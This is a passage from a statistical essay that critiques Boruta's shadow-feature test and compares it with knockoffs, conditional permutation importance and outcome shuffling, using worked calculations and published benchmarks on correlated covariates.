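In his guide, Kursa applied the rule to the iris dataset, which has four measurements of flowers from three species. He added a shuffled copy of each measurement as if it were a real covariate. Boruta confirmed the four measurements and rejected the four shuffled columns, but it needed 17 rounds because one shuffled column had two hits. With eight covariates the threshold is 0.00125, and the chance of two or fewer heads is 0.0021 in 16 tosses and 0.00117 in 17.

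With many shadows, an irrelevant covariate wins much less often than a fair coin lands heads. *When Features Beat Noise* (Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a covariate whose score is interchangeable with those of l noise columns beats the best of them with probability 1/(l + 1), or about 2% of the time against 50 shadows. A covariate that wins half its rounds against 50 shadows is as strong as the best of them typically is, which is unusual for noise. The coin test therefore looks very conservative about confirming covariates. It can also reject a covariate with a weak but real effect, because the best of many shadows is hard to beat.

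The Bonferroni correction allows for the number of covariates but not for the repeated testing. *Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests* (2023) describes it as applied afresh at each round, so a covariate gets up to 100 chances to reach significance. BorutaPy, the most widely used Python version, instead controls the false discovery rate across covariates and then applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of rounds, at a level of 0.05, according to *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features* (Chowdhury and Kamal, 2026). The two packages can therefore reach different decisions on the same data.

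### The rounds reuse the same rows

The coin test has a more serious problem. Each round uses new shadows and a new forest, but the same rows, real covariates and outcome. If an irrelevant covariate happens to be correlated with the outcome in this sample, it keeps that correlation in every round. Thirteen wins in a row are therefore good evidence that its high score is not an accident of the forest or of one set of shadows, but much weaker evidence that the score is not an accident of the sample.

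To gauge the size of the problem, suppose all 50 covariates are irrelevant and independent of each other, Boruta keeps every column throughout, and the forest is so large that a column's score depends only on its chance association with the outcome. The real covariates are then just one set of 50 noise columns, and each round adds another set. After 13 rounds there are 14 sets, and the highest score is equally likely to be in any of them. It has a 1/14 chance, or 7%, of belonging to a real covariate, which must then have won all 13 rounds. Under the coin test, the chance that any of the 50 covariates does this is at most 50/8,192, or 0.6%.

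More rounds make a false confirmation more likely. Over 100 rounds, the best real covariate is equally likely to have any number of wins from 0 to 100, so it gets 69 or more with probability 32/101, or about 32%. As the number of rounds grows, the probability of a false confirmation approaches 50%.

The previous section's p-value, based on the largest shuffled score, gives the same figures. A covariate that wins 69 rounds and loses 31 has a p-value of (1 + 31)/(1 + 100), or 0.32. To get a p-value of 0.05 or less, it must win at least 96 of the 100 rounds.

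Real runs differ from this calculation in two ways. In a forest of ordinary size the scores fluctuate, which makes a noise column less likely to win many times in a row. But when Boruta deletes rejected covariates, it also stops making shadows of them, so the remaining covariates have fewer shadows to beat.

Sinha and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a related method, which adds one to five columns of random numbers, resamples the rows 150 times, and refits the model to each resample. When they shuffled the outcome of a credit card fraud dataset, covariates beat a single noise column in 51% of rounds in one run and 48% in another, close to the 50% that theory predicts. Yet a simple sign test on the number of wins had a family-wise error rate (the chance of at least one false finding) of 85%, and of 100% on a dataset of airline customers. The average number of wins can be right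 even when the wins are concentrated in the few covariates that have chance associations with the outcome. Boruta uses a different test, and its error rate should be lower because the best of 50 shadows is much harder to beat than the best of five noise columns.

An earlier test for random forests had a similar flaw. *Approximate False Positive Rate Control in Selection Frequency for Random Forest* (2014) recounts that Breiman and Cutler proposed a significance test for permutation importance, and that Strobl and Zeileis then showed that its z-scores grow without limit as the forest gets more trees. An analyst could therefore make a result more significant just by growing more trees. Boruta avoids this problem because it only compares columns within the same forest, but adding rounds can have much the same effect. The same is true of ACE. If its threshold is the 95th percentile of the copies'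 scores, about 5% of irrelevant covariates will have chance associations strong enough to exceed it, and with enough rounds the t-test will find them significant.

Boruta's developers do not seem to have answered this objection directly. The closest thing to a reply is in Kursa's guide, and it is more a concession than a rebuttal. He calls Boruta a heuristic with no strict guarantees. He also says that when a table has far more columns than rows, chance correlations can be as strong as real effects, and that searching for all relevant covariates "won't magically help distinguish both".

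A better defence is that the expected number of false findings is small. Even with unlimited rounds, each of the 50 irrelevant covariates has only about a 1.4% chance of beating the best shadow more than half the time, so we expect about 0.7 false findings per table. That is acceptable for a list of candidates to investigate further, but a level of 0.01 does not mean a 1% risk of confirming noise.

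### All relevant covariates, or the smallest sufficient set

Most selection methods look for the smallest set of covariates that predicts as well as the full table. Boruta aims to find every covariate that carries information about the outcome, including those that repeat what others contain. *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2011) explains the difference by defining two kinds of relevance, assuming an ideal classifier. A covariate is strongly relevant if removing it always makes the predictions worse. It is weakly relevant if removing it from the full table does no harm but adding it to some smaller set of covariates improves the predictions. The all-relevant problem is to find both kinds.

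The Boruta package includes a dataset that shows why this matters. Its outcome is 1 when exactly one of two yes/no covariates, A and B, is true, like the two coins in the first section. The table also has the columns "A or B", "A and B" and "not A", plus three irrelevant ones. The columns A and B together predict the outcome perfectly, and so does the pair "A or B" and "A and B". The outcome can still be predicted perfectly after removing any single column, so no column is strongly relevant, but five are weakly relevant. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient set could keep only two of those five.

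The better aim depends on the purpose. Someone designing a diagnostic test for a cancer wants as few genes as possible, while someone studying how the cancer works wants all the genes involved. Kursa also argues that small sets are risky when there are many columns and few rows. A column with a strong chance correlation can make a real cause look redundant, and a method that removes redundancy may then keep that column and drop the cause. An all-relevant method is more likely to keep both.

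Kursa and Rudnicki argue for permuted copies by first explaining why it is hard to show that a covariate is irrelevant. A covariate matters if removing it lowers accuracy, but if accuracy stays the same, another covariate may have taken its place. A low correlation with the outcome doesn't prove that a covariate is irrelevant either, as the example of the two coins shows. They therefore turn to the importance score from a model that gives redundant covariates a chance to contribute, such as a random forest, where each split considers only a random selection of columns. The weakest relevant covariates will still have very low scores, so the analyst needs the shadows as a null baseline.

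In a test on the iris data, Kursa added a copy of the outcome as a covariate. The copy made all four measurements redundant, but Boruta still confirmed them as important.

I think this is a better argument for the random forest than for the permuted copies. ACE uses the same copies to find a compact set of features, so they are compatible with either aim. The copies only test whether a score is higher than noise would produce.

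### Benchmarks

Kursa and Rudnicki (2010) tested Boruta on Madelon, an artificial dataset with 2,000 rows and 500 columns, of which 20 are relevant. Boruta confirmed those 20 and rejected the other 480. They also split the data ten times into training and test rows. Forests trained on the confirmed columns misclassified about 10% of the test rows, compared with 29% for forests trained on all the columns. Forests that used the same number of top-ranked columns from an ordinary importance ranking did about equally well, so Boruta's main contribution to prediction was determining how many columns to keep.

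For the harder 2011 tests, Kursa and Rudnicki generated data with ten relevant columns, varied the numbers of rows and columns to get 30 settings, and repeated each setting 15 times. Boruta found all ten columns in 20 of the 30 settings. Its best F-score, which combines the share of relevant columns found with the share of findings that are correct, was 0.93. If it found all ten columns in that setting, the score corresponds to about 1.5 false findings per run. ACE had lower F-scores throughout and failed to finish within 350 hours of processor time in seven settings.

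They also added columns of random numbers to four real datasets. In three of them, Boruta confirmed about two of the added columns when the table had 125 columns, and about six when it had 2,000. Both numbers exceed the 0.7 calculated above. These tests may predate the correction for the number of covariates, which would explain part of the difference. Deleting rejected columns probably explains some of it too.

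A test on gene activity in 38 leukaemia patients looks better for Boruta, but it may be weak evidence against the objection. Kursa and Rudnicki added 1,000 permuted genes to the 3,051 real ones, and Boruta confirmed none of the permuted genes in 15 repeats. They considered this a very strong hint that the genes it confirmed were connected with the disease. However, the permuted genes had to beat the best of 4,051 shadows. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, there is only a 16% chance that any of 1,000 noise columns would do so in most rounds. If all 15 repeats used the same permuted genes, finding none is the most likely result even if the objection is correct.

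Boruta confirmed 82 of the real genes with 500 trees per forest and 261 with 100,000. Kursa and Rudnicki attribute the increase to weak effects that small forests miss. Some of the additional genes could also have chance associations that a larger forest measures more precisely.

In the simulations in *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, which compared Boruta with other methods based on random forests, false discovery rates were generally low, and all the methods found about 60% of the relevant covariates when few covariates were relevant. Kursa (2014) compared four methods on gene data in *Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods*. Boruta selected the most genes, but classifiers trained on the four selections were equally accurate. That fits Boruta's aim of finding all relevant covariates, since redundant genes lengthen the list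 without improving the predictions.

The forest's settings can strongly affect which features Boruta selects. BorutaPy's documentation recommends trees between three and seven levels deep, and Chowdhury and Kamal tested this advice on 10,469 tumours of 33 cancer types. After a first filter left 3,000 candidate genes, their implementation of Boruta confirmed 1,659 genes with unlimited depth but only 472 with a depth of five. A tree with five levels of splits has at most 32 end groups, too few to give each cancer type its own. The top 500 genes at the two depths overlapped by 0.37, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Changing only the random seed gave overlaps of 0.84 at depth five and 0.93 at unlimited depth.

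The shallow trees seem to have missed real signal. The best 50 genes from the deep trees gave a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across cancer types) of 0.889, against 0.809 for the best 50 from the shallow trees. In a second task with only five classes, depth made little difference. Chowdhury and Kamal recommend leaving the depth unlimited.

About a third of the candidate genes were also correlated with a measure of sample quality among tumours of the same type. Shadows don't control for this, because shuffling breaks a gene's link with sample quality as well as its link with the disease. If sample quality differs between cancer types, a gene that only tracks quality does predict cancer type, so it can score higher than its shadows. Removing these genes before running Boruta barely changed the accuracy.

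Sinha and colleagues compared Boruta with knockoffs, synthetic covariates that keep the correlations between columns, and with their own method. In their main simulations, 20 of 50 covariates affected a yes/no outcome, all the covariates shared a common factor that made them correlated, and each setting had 20 repeats. With 500 rows, Boruta found about 68% of the relevant covariates when there was no correlation and 51% when the correlation was strong. Knockoffs found 76% and 29%. With 1,000 rows, Boruta wrongly selected up to 39% of the irrelevant covariates, while knockoffs selected between 3% and 12%. (Sinha and colleagues also ran simulations with 900 covariates, but they give the number of relevant ones as 20 in one place and 700 in another, so those results are hard to interpret.)

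How bad the 39% is depends on what counts as irrelevant. Sinha and colleagues counted every conditionally irrelevant covariate, but most of these are still correlated with the outcome because of the common factor. By Kursa and Rudnicki's definition that makes them weakly relevant, and Boruta is supposed to select weakly relevant covariates, so many of these selections are probably correct under that definition. They are still errors for an analyst who wants to know which covariates matter once the others are known, and adding more shadows or rounds would not remove them.

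## Correlated covariates and the case for knockoffs

Shuffling a column breaks its links with both the outcome and the other covariates. Real covariates that add nothing to a prediction usually still have both kinds of link. The developers of knockoffs, synthetic covariates that keep the correlations between covariates, therefore argue that a permuted copy is no use as a control for an individual covariate.

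### Explanatory power without relevance

Sesia, Sabatti and Candès (2018) argued in *Rejoinder* that a negative control needs as much explanatory power as the irrelevant covariate it stands for. They were replying to critics of their method for finding the genetic variants behind a trait. Nearby variants tend to be inherited together, so a variant with no effect of its own can predict the trait quite well if it is next to one that has an effect, but a permuted copy of it has almost no explanatory power.

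Their example has two covariates with variance 1 and a correlation of 1/2. The outcome is $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1, so $X_2$ is irrelevant once $X_1$ is known.

| Column | Correlation with $X_1$ | Correlation with $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Permuted copy of $X_2$ | about 0 | about 0 |
| Knockoff of $X_2$ | 0.5 | 0.35 |

(Sesia and colleagues give 1/2 as the correlation between $X_2$ and $Y$, but that is the covariance. $Y$ has variance 2, so the correlation is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. The argument works just as well with the lower number.)

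With 100 rows, about 95% of permuted copies have a correlation with the outcome between −0.2 and 0.2. The correlation of $X_2$ with the outcome would fall outside that range in about 95% of such tables. An analyst who used the permuted copies as the null baseline would nearly always declare $X_2$ important.

The critics had suggested that knockoffs merely formalised an older idea. In *Controlling variable selection by the addition of pseudovariables*, Wu, Boos and Stefanski (2007) wanted to control the proportion of uninformative covariates in a selected model. They added a known number of artificial covariates (pseudovariables) and monitored how many the selection procedure chose. For this to work, the procedure should be as likely, on average, to select a pseudovariable as a real uninformative covariate, and adding pseudovariables should not change its chance of selecting informative covariates.

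Sesia and colleagues call these conditions a wish list, because none of the four kinds of pseudovariable that Wu and colleagues proposed meets the first one. One kind is a column of fresh random numbers, which is uncorrelated with $X_1$. Another is made by shuffling whole rows of the real covariates. The shuffled $X_1$ and $X_2$ keep their correlation of 1/2, but the correlation between the real $X_1$ and the shuffled $X_2$ is 1/(2n), or 0.005 for 100 rows. The other two kinds are versions of these that the analyst adjusts to be exactly uncorrelated with every real covariate in the sample. The adjustment helps with the second condition, because adding the adjusted columns leaves the real covariates' least-squares coefficients unchanged, but it doesn't make the columns any more like $X_2$.

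Sesia and colleagues also ran a simulation with 1,000 rows and 1,000 covariates, 60 of which affected the outcome. They used ridge regression, which pulls all the coefficients towards zero, to score the real covariates alongside artificial ones. Knockoffs were as likely as the irrelevant real covariates to get a high score, but permuted covariates and columns of random noise were less likely.

### Adjusting the score for the other covariates

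The two-covariate example uses raw correlations with the outcome, but most importance scores come from models that include all the covariates. In a least-squares regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$ together, the coefficient of $X_2$ averages zero, just like the coefficient of a permuted copy.

It doesn't, because the coefficient of $X_2$ varies more from sample to sample. The regression can only learn about $X_2$ from the part of it that $X_1$ doesn't predict, and that part has a variance of $1 - r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose the analyst shuffles each column separately and fits the combined table of real and permuted columns. With $n$ rows and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the standard deviations of the two coefficients are approximately

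$$\mathrm{sd}(\hat\beta_2) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(1-r^2)}}, \qquad \mathrm{sd}(\hat\beta_2^*) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\hat\beta_2^*$ belongs to the permuted copy. If the analyst sets a cutoff that only 5% of permuted copies exceed in absolute value, the irrelevant $X_2$ exceeds it with probability $P(|Z| > 1.96\sqrt{1-r^2})$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

| Correlation $r$ | Spread of $\hat\beta_2$ relative to the permuted copy's | False positives at a nominal 5% |
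|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 78% |

More rows don't help, since they shrink both standard deviations by the same factor, and more shuffles only estimate the wrong cutoff more precisely.

For least squares, an easy fix is to divide each coefficient by its standard error. The sum-of-squares score in the earlier three-covariate example makes an equivalent adjustment. But this fix is the ordinary t-test, which needs no permuted copies, and random forests and neural networks have no comparable formula.

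Shuffling whole rows would also equalise the two spreads in this regression, because the permuted copies would then be as correlated with each other as the originals are. But if the model penalises large coefficients, it assigns some of the credit for $X_1$ to $X_2$. In the example with a correlation of 1/2, a ridge regression whose penalty weight equals the number of rows gives large-sample coefficients of 0.47 for $X_1$ and 0.13 for $X_2$, although the true value for $X_2$ is zero. The coefficient of a permuted copy converges to zero under either method of shuffling, so with enough rows $X_2$ will always have the larger coefficient. I expect random forests to behave similarly, because they also divide credit between correlated columns.

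### How knockoffs work

Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, define a set of knockoffs $\tilde X_1, \dots, \tilde X_p$ by two conditions. The first is exchangeability: the analyst can swap any of the covariates with their own knockoffs without changing the joint distribution of the whole set. With two covariates, for example, it must be possible to swap only the second:

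$$(X_1, X_2, \tilde X_1, \tilde X_2) \overset{d}{=} (X_1, \tilde X_2, \tilde X_1, X_2),$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. The second condition is that the knockoffs add no information about the outcome once the real covariates are known, $\tilde X \perp Y \mid X$. This holds automatically if the analyst builds them without looking at the outcome.

Permuted copies meet the second condition but generally fail the first. If the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 1/2, swapping $X_2$ with its permuted copy reduces that correlation to about 0.

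Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, introduced the method for linear regression, where it is enough to match the correlations in the sample. Write $\mathbf{X}$ for the table of real covariates, scaled so that each column has length 1, and $\Sigma = \mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{X}$ for their correlations. The knockoff table $\tilde{\mathbf{X}}$ must satisfy

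$$\tilde{\mathbf{X}}^\top \tilde{\mathbf{X}} = \Sigma, \qquad \mathbf{X}^\top \tilde{\mathbf{X}} = \Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s).$$

The knockoffs are correlated with each other as the originals are, and each knockoff is correlated with every *other* original as its own original is. The analyst can choose only $s_j$, which sets the correlation between a covariate and its own knockoff to $1 - s_j$. An exact copy of the table, with every $s_j$ equal to zero, meets these conditions but is useless because a copy always ties with its original. The analyst therefore makes each $s_j$ as large as the correlations allow.

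The rest of the procedure goes like this:

1. Fit one model to the 2p real and knockoff columns together, and compute an importance score for each.
2. For each covariate, take the difference $W_j = S_j - \tilde S_j$ between its own score and its knockoff's.
3. Choose a target $q$ for the false discovery rate (the expected share of false findings among the covariates selected), such as 0.1.
4. Find the smallest threshold $t$ at which the estimated share of false findings is no more than $q$, and select every covariate with $W_j \ge t$.

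The score can come from almost any model, provided that swapping a covariate with its knockoff only reverses the sign of $W_j$. Barber and Candès used the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero when its penalty is large. They scored each column by the largest penalty at which its coefficient was still nonzero. Their $W_j$ was the larger of the two scores, with a plus sign if it belonged to the original and a minus sign if it belonged to the knockoff. According to *Bayesian Knockoff Filter* (2021), the version that takes the difference between lasso coefficients dates from 2018.

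The estimate in step 4 works because an irrelevant covariate and its knockoff are interchangeable, so the sign of $W_j$ is a fair coin toss. Among irrelevant covariates, about as many should have scores of $t$ or more as have scores of $-t$ or less. The analyst can't tell which of the high scorers are irrelevant, but can count the covariates with strongly negative scores and use that count instead:

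$$T = \min\left\{t > 0 : \frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max(\#\{j : W_j \ge t\},\, 1)} \le q\right\}.$$

For example, if 11 covariates score 2 or more and one scores −2 or less, the estimated share of false findings at a threshold of 2 is (1 + 1)/11, or 18%. This meets a target of 20% but not one of 10%.

Barber and Candès proved that this rule keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$ for any number of rows that the construction allows, any correlations between the covariates and any true coefficients. The analyst doesn't need to know the noise level. They also proved a slightly weaker result for a version without the extra 1 in the numerator. The extra 1 is in general necessary for the full guarantee, according to *Response-guided knockoffs for prespecified directional FDR control in linear models* (2026). It also means that the rule selects either no covariates or at least $1/q$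 of them. With a target of 10%, a table with five relevant covariates will usually give either no findings or at least ten, of which about half are false.

If the analyst puts permuted copies through the same filter, the coin toss is no longer fair. In the least-squares example with a correlation of 0.9, the irrelevant $X_2$ has a larger coefficient than its permuted copy 74% of the time, not 50%. The number of negative scores would then seriously underestimate the number of false findings.

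### The price of knockoffs

The original construction requires a linear model with normally distributed noise and, in its simplest form, at least twice as many rows as covariates, but it assumes nothing about how the covariates are distributed. The 2018 extension, model-X knockoffs, allows nonlinear relationships and works with any number of rows. However, as *False Discovery Rate Control via Debiased Lasso* (2018) points out, the analyst must know the joint distribution of the covariates.

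This can be realistic in genetics, where researchers have good statistical models of how variants are inherited together and large datasets to fit them to. Sesia and colleagues based their knockoffs on those models. Nobody has such a model for, say, a table of hospital records with a mix of test results, diagnoses and missing entries. Watson and Wright cite a proof that no efficient procedure can generate knockoffs for every possible distribution.

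An approximate model of the covariates' distribution may be good enough. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proves a bound on the share of false findings in this case. The bound covers only the irrelevant covariates whose knockoffs are reasonably accurate, since a badly built knockoff may be "completely off" as a negative control. Sesia and colleagues say knockoffs are usually robust in practice, but acknowledge concrete examples where a wrong model produces too many false positives.

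Knockoffs also have little power when two covariates are near-duplicates. Suppose two covariates have a correlation $r$ of at least 0.5, and each has the same correlation with its own knockoff. That second correlation must be at least $2r - 1$, which is 0 when $r$ is 0.5, 0.8 when $r$ is 0.9 and 0.98 when $r$ is 0.99. At 0.98 the knockoff is almost identical to the original, so even a covariate with a strong effect will score only slightly higher than its knockoff. This probably explains much of the drop in power in the simulations described earlier, where knockoffs found 76% of the relevant covariates with no correlation and 29% with strong correlation.

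Sesia and colleagues reply that the difficulty is in the question, because no method can tell which of two variants matters given the other if they are nearly identical in the sample. They suggest asking whether the pair as a whole adds anything to the remaining covariates, and they group similar variants before testing. They also tried a setting that their critics had designed to be unfavourable to knockoffs, with 500 covariates in pairs correlated at 0.9. Knockoffs with the lasso were much more powerful there than ordinary linear regression followed by a standard correction for multiple testing.

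I find this reply convincing for exact knockoffs but less so for approximate ones. In another simulation, Sesia and colleagues generated knockoffs from a normal approximation. These knockoffs were almost identical to the original covariates and had no power, while knockoffs built from the true distribution of the same data did have power. Some of the loss of power can therefore come from how the knockoffs are constructed.

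Knockoffs also have smaller drawbacks. They are random, so a second set can lead to a different selection, and the filter doesn't give a p-value for each covariate. *The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) adds that the analyst has to plan for knockoffs before training. The model must take twice as many columns, which may make its predictions worse, and anyone who uses it later needs to generate knockoffs for every new case.

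### Conditional tests that leave the model alone

Several methods avoid doubling the table. They train a model once on the real covariates, then replace one column in the held-out data with values that are plausible given the other columns but contain no further information about the outcome. If the predictions get worse, the column was contributing information that the other columns did not.

Watson and Wright's conditional predictive impact test replaces a covariate with its knockoff and compares the model's loss on each held-out row before and after. A paired test then gives a p-value and a confidence interval for the average difference. The null hypothesis is that the real column gives no lower expected loss than the knockoff, which is a little weaker than conditional irrelevance. For example, a covariate that affects only the spread of the outcome will not reduce squared error, so the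 test will tend to miss it.

The holdout randomization test draws K replacements for the column from its distribution given all the others. If $L$ is the loss with the real column and $\tilde L_k$ the loss with replacement $k$, the p-value is

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \tilde L_k \le L\}}{1 + K}.$$

This is like the permutation p-value in the earlier section on comparing fits, but the replacements keep the column's links with the other covariates. Tansey and colleagues tested it on 100 simulated datasets, each with 500 rows and 500 covariates. All pairs of covariates had a correlation of 0.5, and 40 covariates affected the outcome. The target false discovery rate was 10%. When they shuffled each column in the held-out data, the actual rate was nearly 80%. When they drew replacements from an estimated conditional distribution, the rate was much lower but still above 10%. It fell to about the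 target once they allowed for errors in the estimate.

With the lasso, a cross-validated version of the test detected 45% of the relevant covariates on average, compared with 15% for lasso knockoffs. The test's developers made this comparison on one type of data, but it suggests that the low power of knockoffs is partly due to the particular filter and score.

Conditional permutation is simpler. The analyst trains a second model to predict $X_j$ from the other covariates, shuffles the errors of that model across rows, and adds them back to its predictions:

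$$\tilde X_j = \hat{\mathbb{E}}[X_j \mid X_{-j}] + \text{shuffled error}.$$

In the two-covariate example, the prediction of $X_2$ is half of $X_1$. A person with a high $X_1$ therefore still tends to get a high replacement for $X_2$. The method relies on the errors being independent of the other covariates, which *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) calls a restrictive assumption in general, though it does hold for jointly normal data. It would fail for incomes that vary more among older people than among younger ones, because the shuffle would hand some of the large errors to the young. (The usual abbreviation for conditional permutation importance, CPI, is also the abbreviation for Watson and Wright's test.)

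Reyero Lobo and colleagues proved that conditional permutation is doubly robust, meaning that the score of a conditionally irrelevant covariate goes to zero if either the main model learns to ignore the covariate or the model used for the permutation reproduces its conditional distribution. Leaving a covariate out and retraining requires two accurate models of the outcome. In a linear setting with normal data, the bias for an irrelevant covariate shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$ for conditional permutation and only $1/n$ for leaving it out.

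Burk and colleagues treat ordinary and conditional permutation importance as the two extremes of one method. The analyst picks a set of covariates, and the replacement for $X_j$ must preserve the relationship between $X_j$ and that set. An empty set gives ordinary permutation importance, and the set of all the other covariates gives the conditional version. The analyst can also pick only some of the covariates, such as age and sex.

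### Impossible combinations after training

Correlated covariates cause a separate problem for permutation importance, as the pair of identical columns in the first section showed. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. The training data contain no pregnant men, so these predictions depend on how the model happens to extrapolate.

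In one simulation, the outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Random forests trained on 200 rows correctly responded to $x_1$ alone where there were data. In the empty corners, where one covariate is high and the other low, the trees averaged outcomes from whichever end of the data their splits grouped with the corner, so the predictions also depended on $x_2$. Many of the shuffled points fall in or near those corners, so $x_2$ got a higher importance score than it should have.

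A second simulation had ten covariates and 2,000 rows. The first five covariates had equal effects. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked them above the other three for both random forests and neural networks, and often above a covariate whose effect was 20% larger. Linear regressions kept the correct order. Hooker and Mentch tried four alternatives, in which they replaced the column conditionally, retrained without it, or retrained after an ordinary or conditional replacement. All four avoided the inflation. (A 2021 version of the paper, with Siyu Zhou as a third author, has the title *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.)

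Even a linear model can give an irrelevant covariate a positive score. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, proved this for models trained on a fixed set of rows. Suppose the regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$ gives the irrelevant $X_2$ a small coefficient $\delta$ by chance. To compensate, the coefficient of $X_1$ will on average be too low by $r\delta$. On real data the two errors partly cancel, and together they add $\delta^2(1 - r^2)$ to the expected squared error. After the analyst shuffles $X_2$ they no longer cancel and add $\delta^2(1 + r^2)$. The permutation importance of $X_2$ is the difference,

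$$\delta^2(1 + r^2) - \delta^2(1 - r^2) = 2r^2\delta^2.$$

With 300 training rows, a correlation of 0.8 and a noise variance of 1, this averages about 0.012. That is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the test set grows, so a large enough test set will make it statistically significant.

Chamma and colleagues ran simulations with 300 rows and 100 covariates, arranged in ten blocks of ten. The correlation within each block was 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and five covariates affected the outcome. With a neural network as the model, ordinary permutation importance exceeded the intended 5% false-positive rate as the correlation increased, while conditional permutation stayed at 5%. Both methods ranked the relevant covariates above the irrelevant ones about equally well.

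They also predicted the ages of volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Conditional permutation rejected 16 of the 66 brain measurements that ordinary permutation importance had found significant. Nobody knows which of those 16 matter given the other measurements.

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, use a negative control to detect the problem. They add a column of random numbers before training a random forest, then shuffle each column in turn and measure how far the shuffled points are from the training rows that the forest uses to predict them. If shuffling a real covariate moves the points further than shuffling the random column does, the real covariate's importance score is suspect. The test picked out dependent covariates even when their correlation was zero, but it gradually stopped working as the number of covariates rose towards 250, because distances become similar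 in high dimensions. Foote and Krizanc suggest combining the covariates into a smaller number first.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found that conditional permutation can produce values outside the range of the data. To prevent this, they convert each covariate to a normal distribution, shuffle the errors on that scale and convert back. They tested the method on a standard dataset of 506 Boston neighbourhoods, using a linear regression with interactions between pairs of covariates. The score for ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, fell from about 220 to 0.72. The variance of house values was only about 84, so the original score mostly reflected absurd predictions. A version with knockoffs reduced the score only to 54. The effect on a random forest was much smaller, so the importance of the correction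 depends heavily on the model.

The problem can persist even when covariates are nearly identical. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that permutation importance need not fall to zero even as the correlation between two covariates approaches 1. But correlation doesn't always cause the problem. In a simulation by Reyero Lobo and colleagues with 50 correlated covariates, ordinary permutation importance correctly assigned no importance to the irrelevant ones, because the model had learned not to use them.

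### When this affects a permuted-covariate control

A permuted-covariate control trains its model after the shuffle, so the shuffle alone doesn't make the model extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch make the same point about methods that permute a column and retrain. If the analyst shuffles the pregnancy column before training, the training data include pregnant men, and the model learns that the column is noise.

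The importance score can still introduce the fault. Permutation importance shuffles each column after training. In the true and combined fits, this shuffle breaks the real covariates' correlations and may inflate their scores. The permuted copies in a column-wise control have no correlations to break, so their scores are not inflated. An irrelevant real covariate can then beat the null baseline because it is correlated with another covariate. Boruta's standard score is a form of permutation importance, so it can have this problem.

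In a permuted fit with separately shuffled columns, the second shuffle is harmless because the training data already contain many odd combinations of covariate values. The permuted fit therefore looks clean, but that doesn't show whether the true fit extrapolates.

Neither tree-split gain nor retraining without a covariate involves shuffling after training, so the control avoids the extrapolation problem with these scores. The objection from Sesia and colleagues still applies to tree-split gain, since the trees can give $X_2$ credit that belongs to $X_1$.

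### Which kind of irrelevance?

One reply to Sesia and colleagues is that $X_2$ does predict the outcome. Its correlation of 0.35 makes it relevant by the marginal definition, so an analyst who asks which covariates are associated with the outcome is right to count it. For that analyst, a control with the same explanatory power as $X_2$ would be a mistake because it would hide a real association. Boruta has similar grounds for selecting $X_2$, since it aims to find redundant covariates as well as indispensable ones.

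Sesia and colleagues accept that neither question is right in general. In their example, a researcher measures gene activity in tissue samples to learn which genes change with cancer. This is a marginal question, so a gene counts even if its activity merely follows another gene's.

Sesia and colleagues argue that geneticists looking for the causes of a trait should ask the conditional question. Suppose a study mixes people from two populations with different diets, and diet affects blood lipids. Every variant that is more common in one population will be associated with blood lipids and can score higher than its permuted copy, even if no variant has any effect. But the other variants together identify a person's population, so once they are known, a variant that only indicates ancestry adds no information about blood lipids. They also expect that studies will soon be large enough to detect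 some marginal association for every variant in the genome, which would make the marginal question pointless.

The main question is therefore which kind of irrelevance the analyst wants to test, and people who disagree about importance scores often disagree about this. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), for example, objects that conditional permutation can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated covariates. Chamma and colleagues agree that two near-duplicates will both have a conditional importance of zero, but they regard this as a consequence of the definition, not an error in the method.

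Some permuted-covariate controls fail even for the marginal question, though. The false-positive rates in the least-squares table don't depend on the effect of $X_1$. If $X_1$ has no effect either, $X_2$ is irrelevant in both senses, but at a correlation of 0.9 its coefficient still exceeds the permuted copies' 5% cutoff 39% of the time. This happens because the marginal null hypothesis, as Watson and Wright define it, requires $X_j$ to be independent of both the outcome and the other covariates, so a covariate can violate it just by being correlated with another irrelevant one.

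An analyst asking about marginal association can avoid this by scoring each covariate separately, for instance by its correlation with the outcome. A covariate that is independent of the outcome is then interchangeable with its permuted copies, whatever the other columns contain.

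## The case for shuffling outcomes or whole rows

The argument for shuffling the outcome is that a null baseline should leave the covariates and their correlations intact and break only their link to the outcome. A column-wise shuffle also breaks the correlations among covariates. In the earlier least-squares example, it gave a false-positive rate of 39% instead of 5% for two irrelevant covariates with a correlation of 0.9.

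If the analyst shuffles the outcome instead, the two covariates stay correlated in the refitted model. Their coefficients then vary as much from shuffle to shuffle as they would from sample to sample, and the false-positive rate goes back to 5%.

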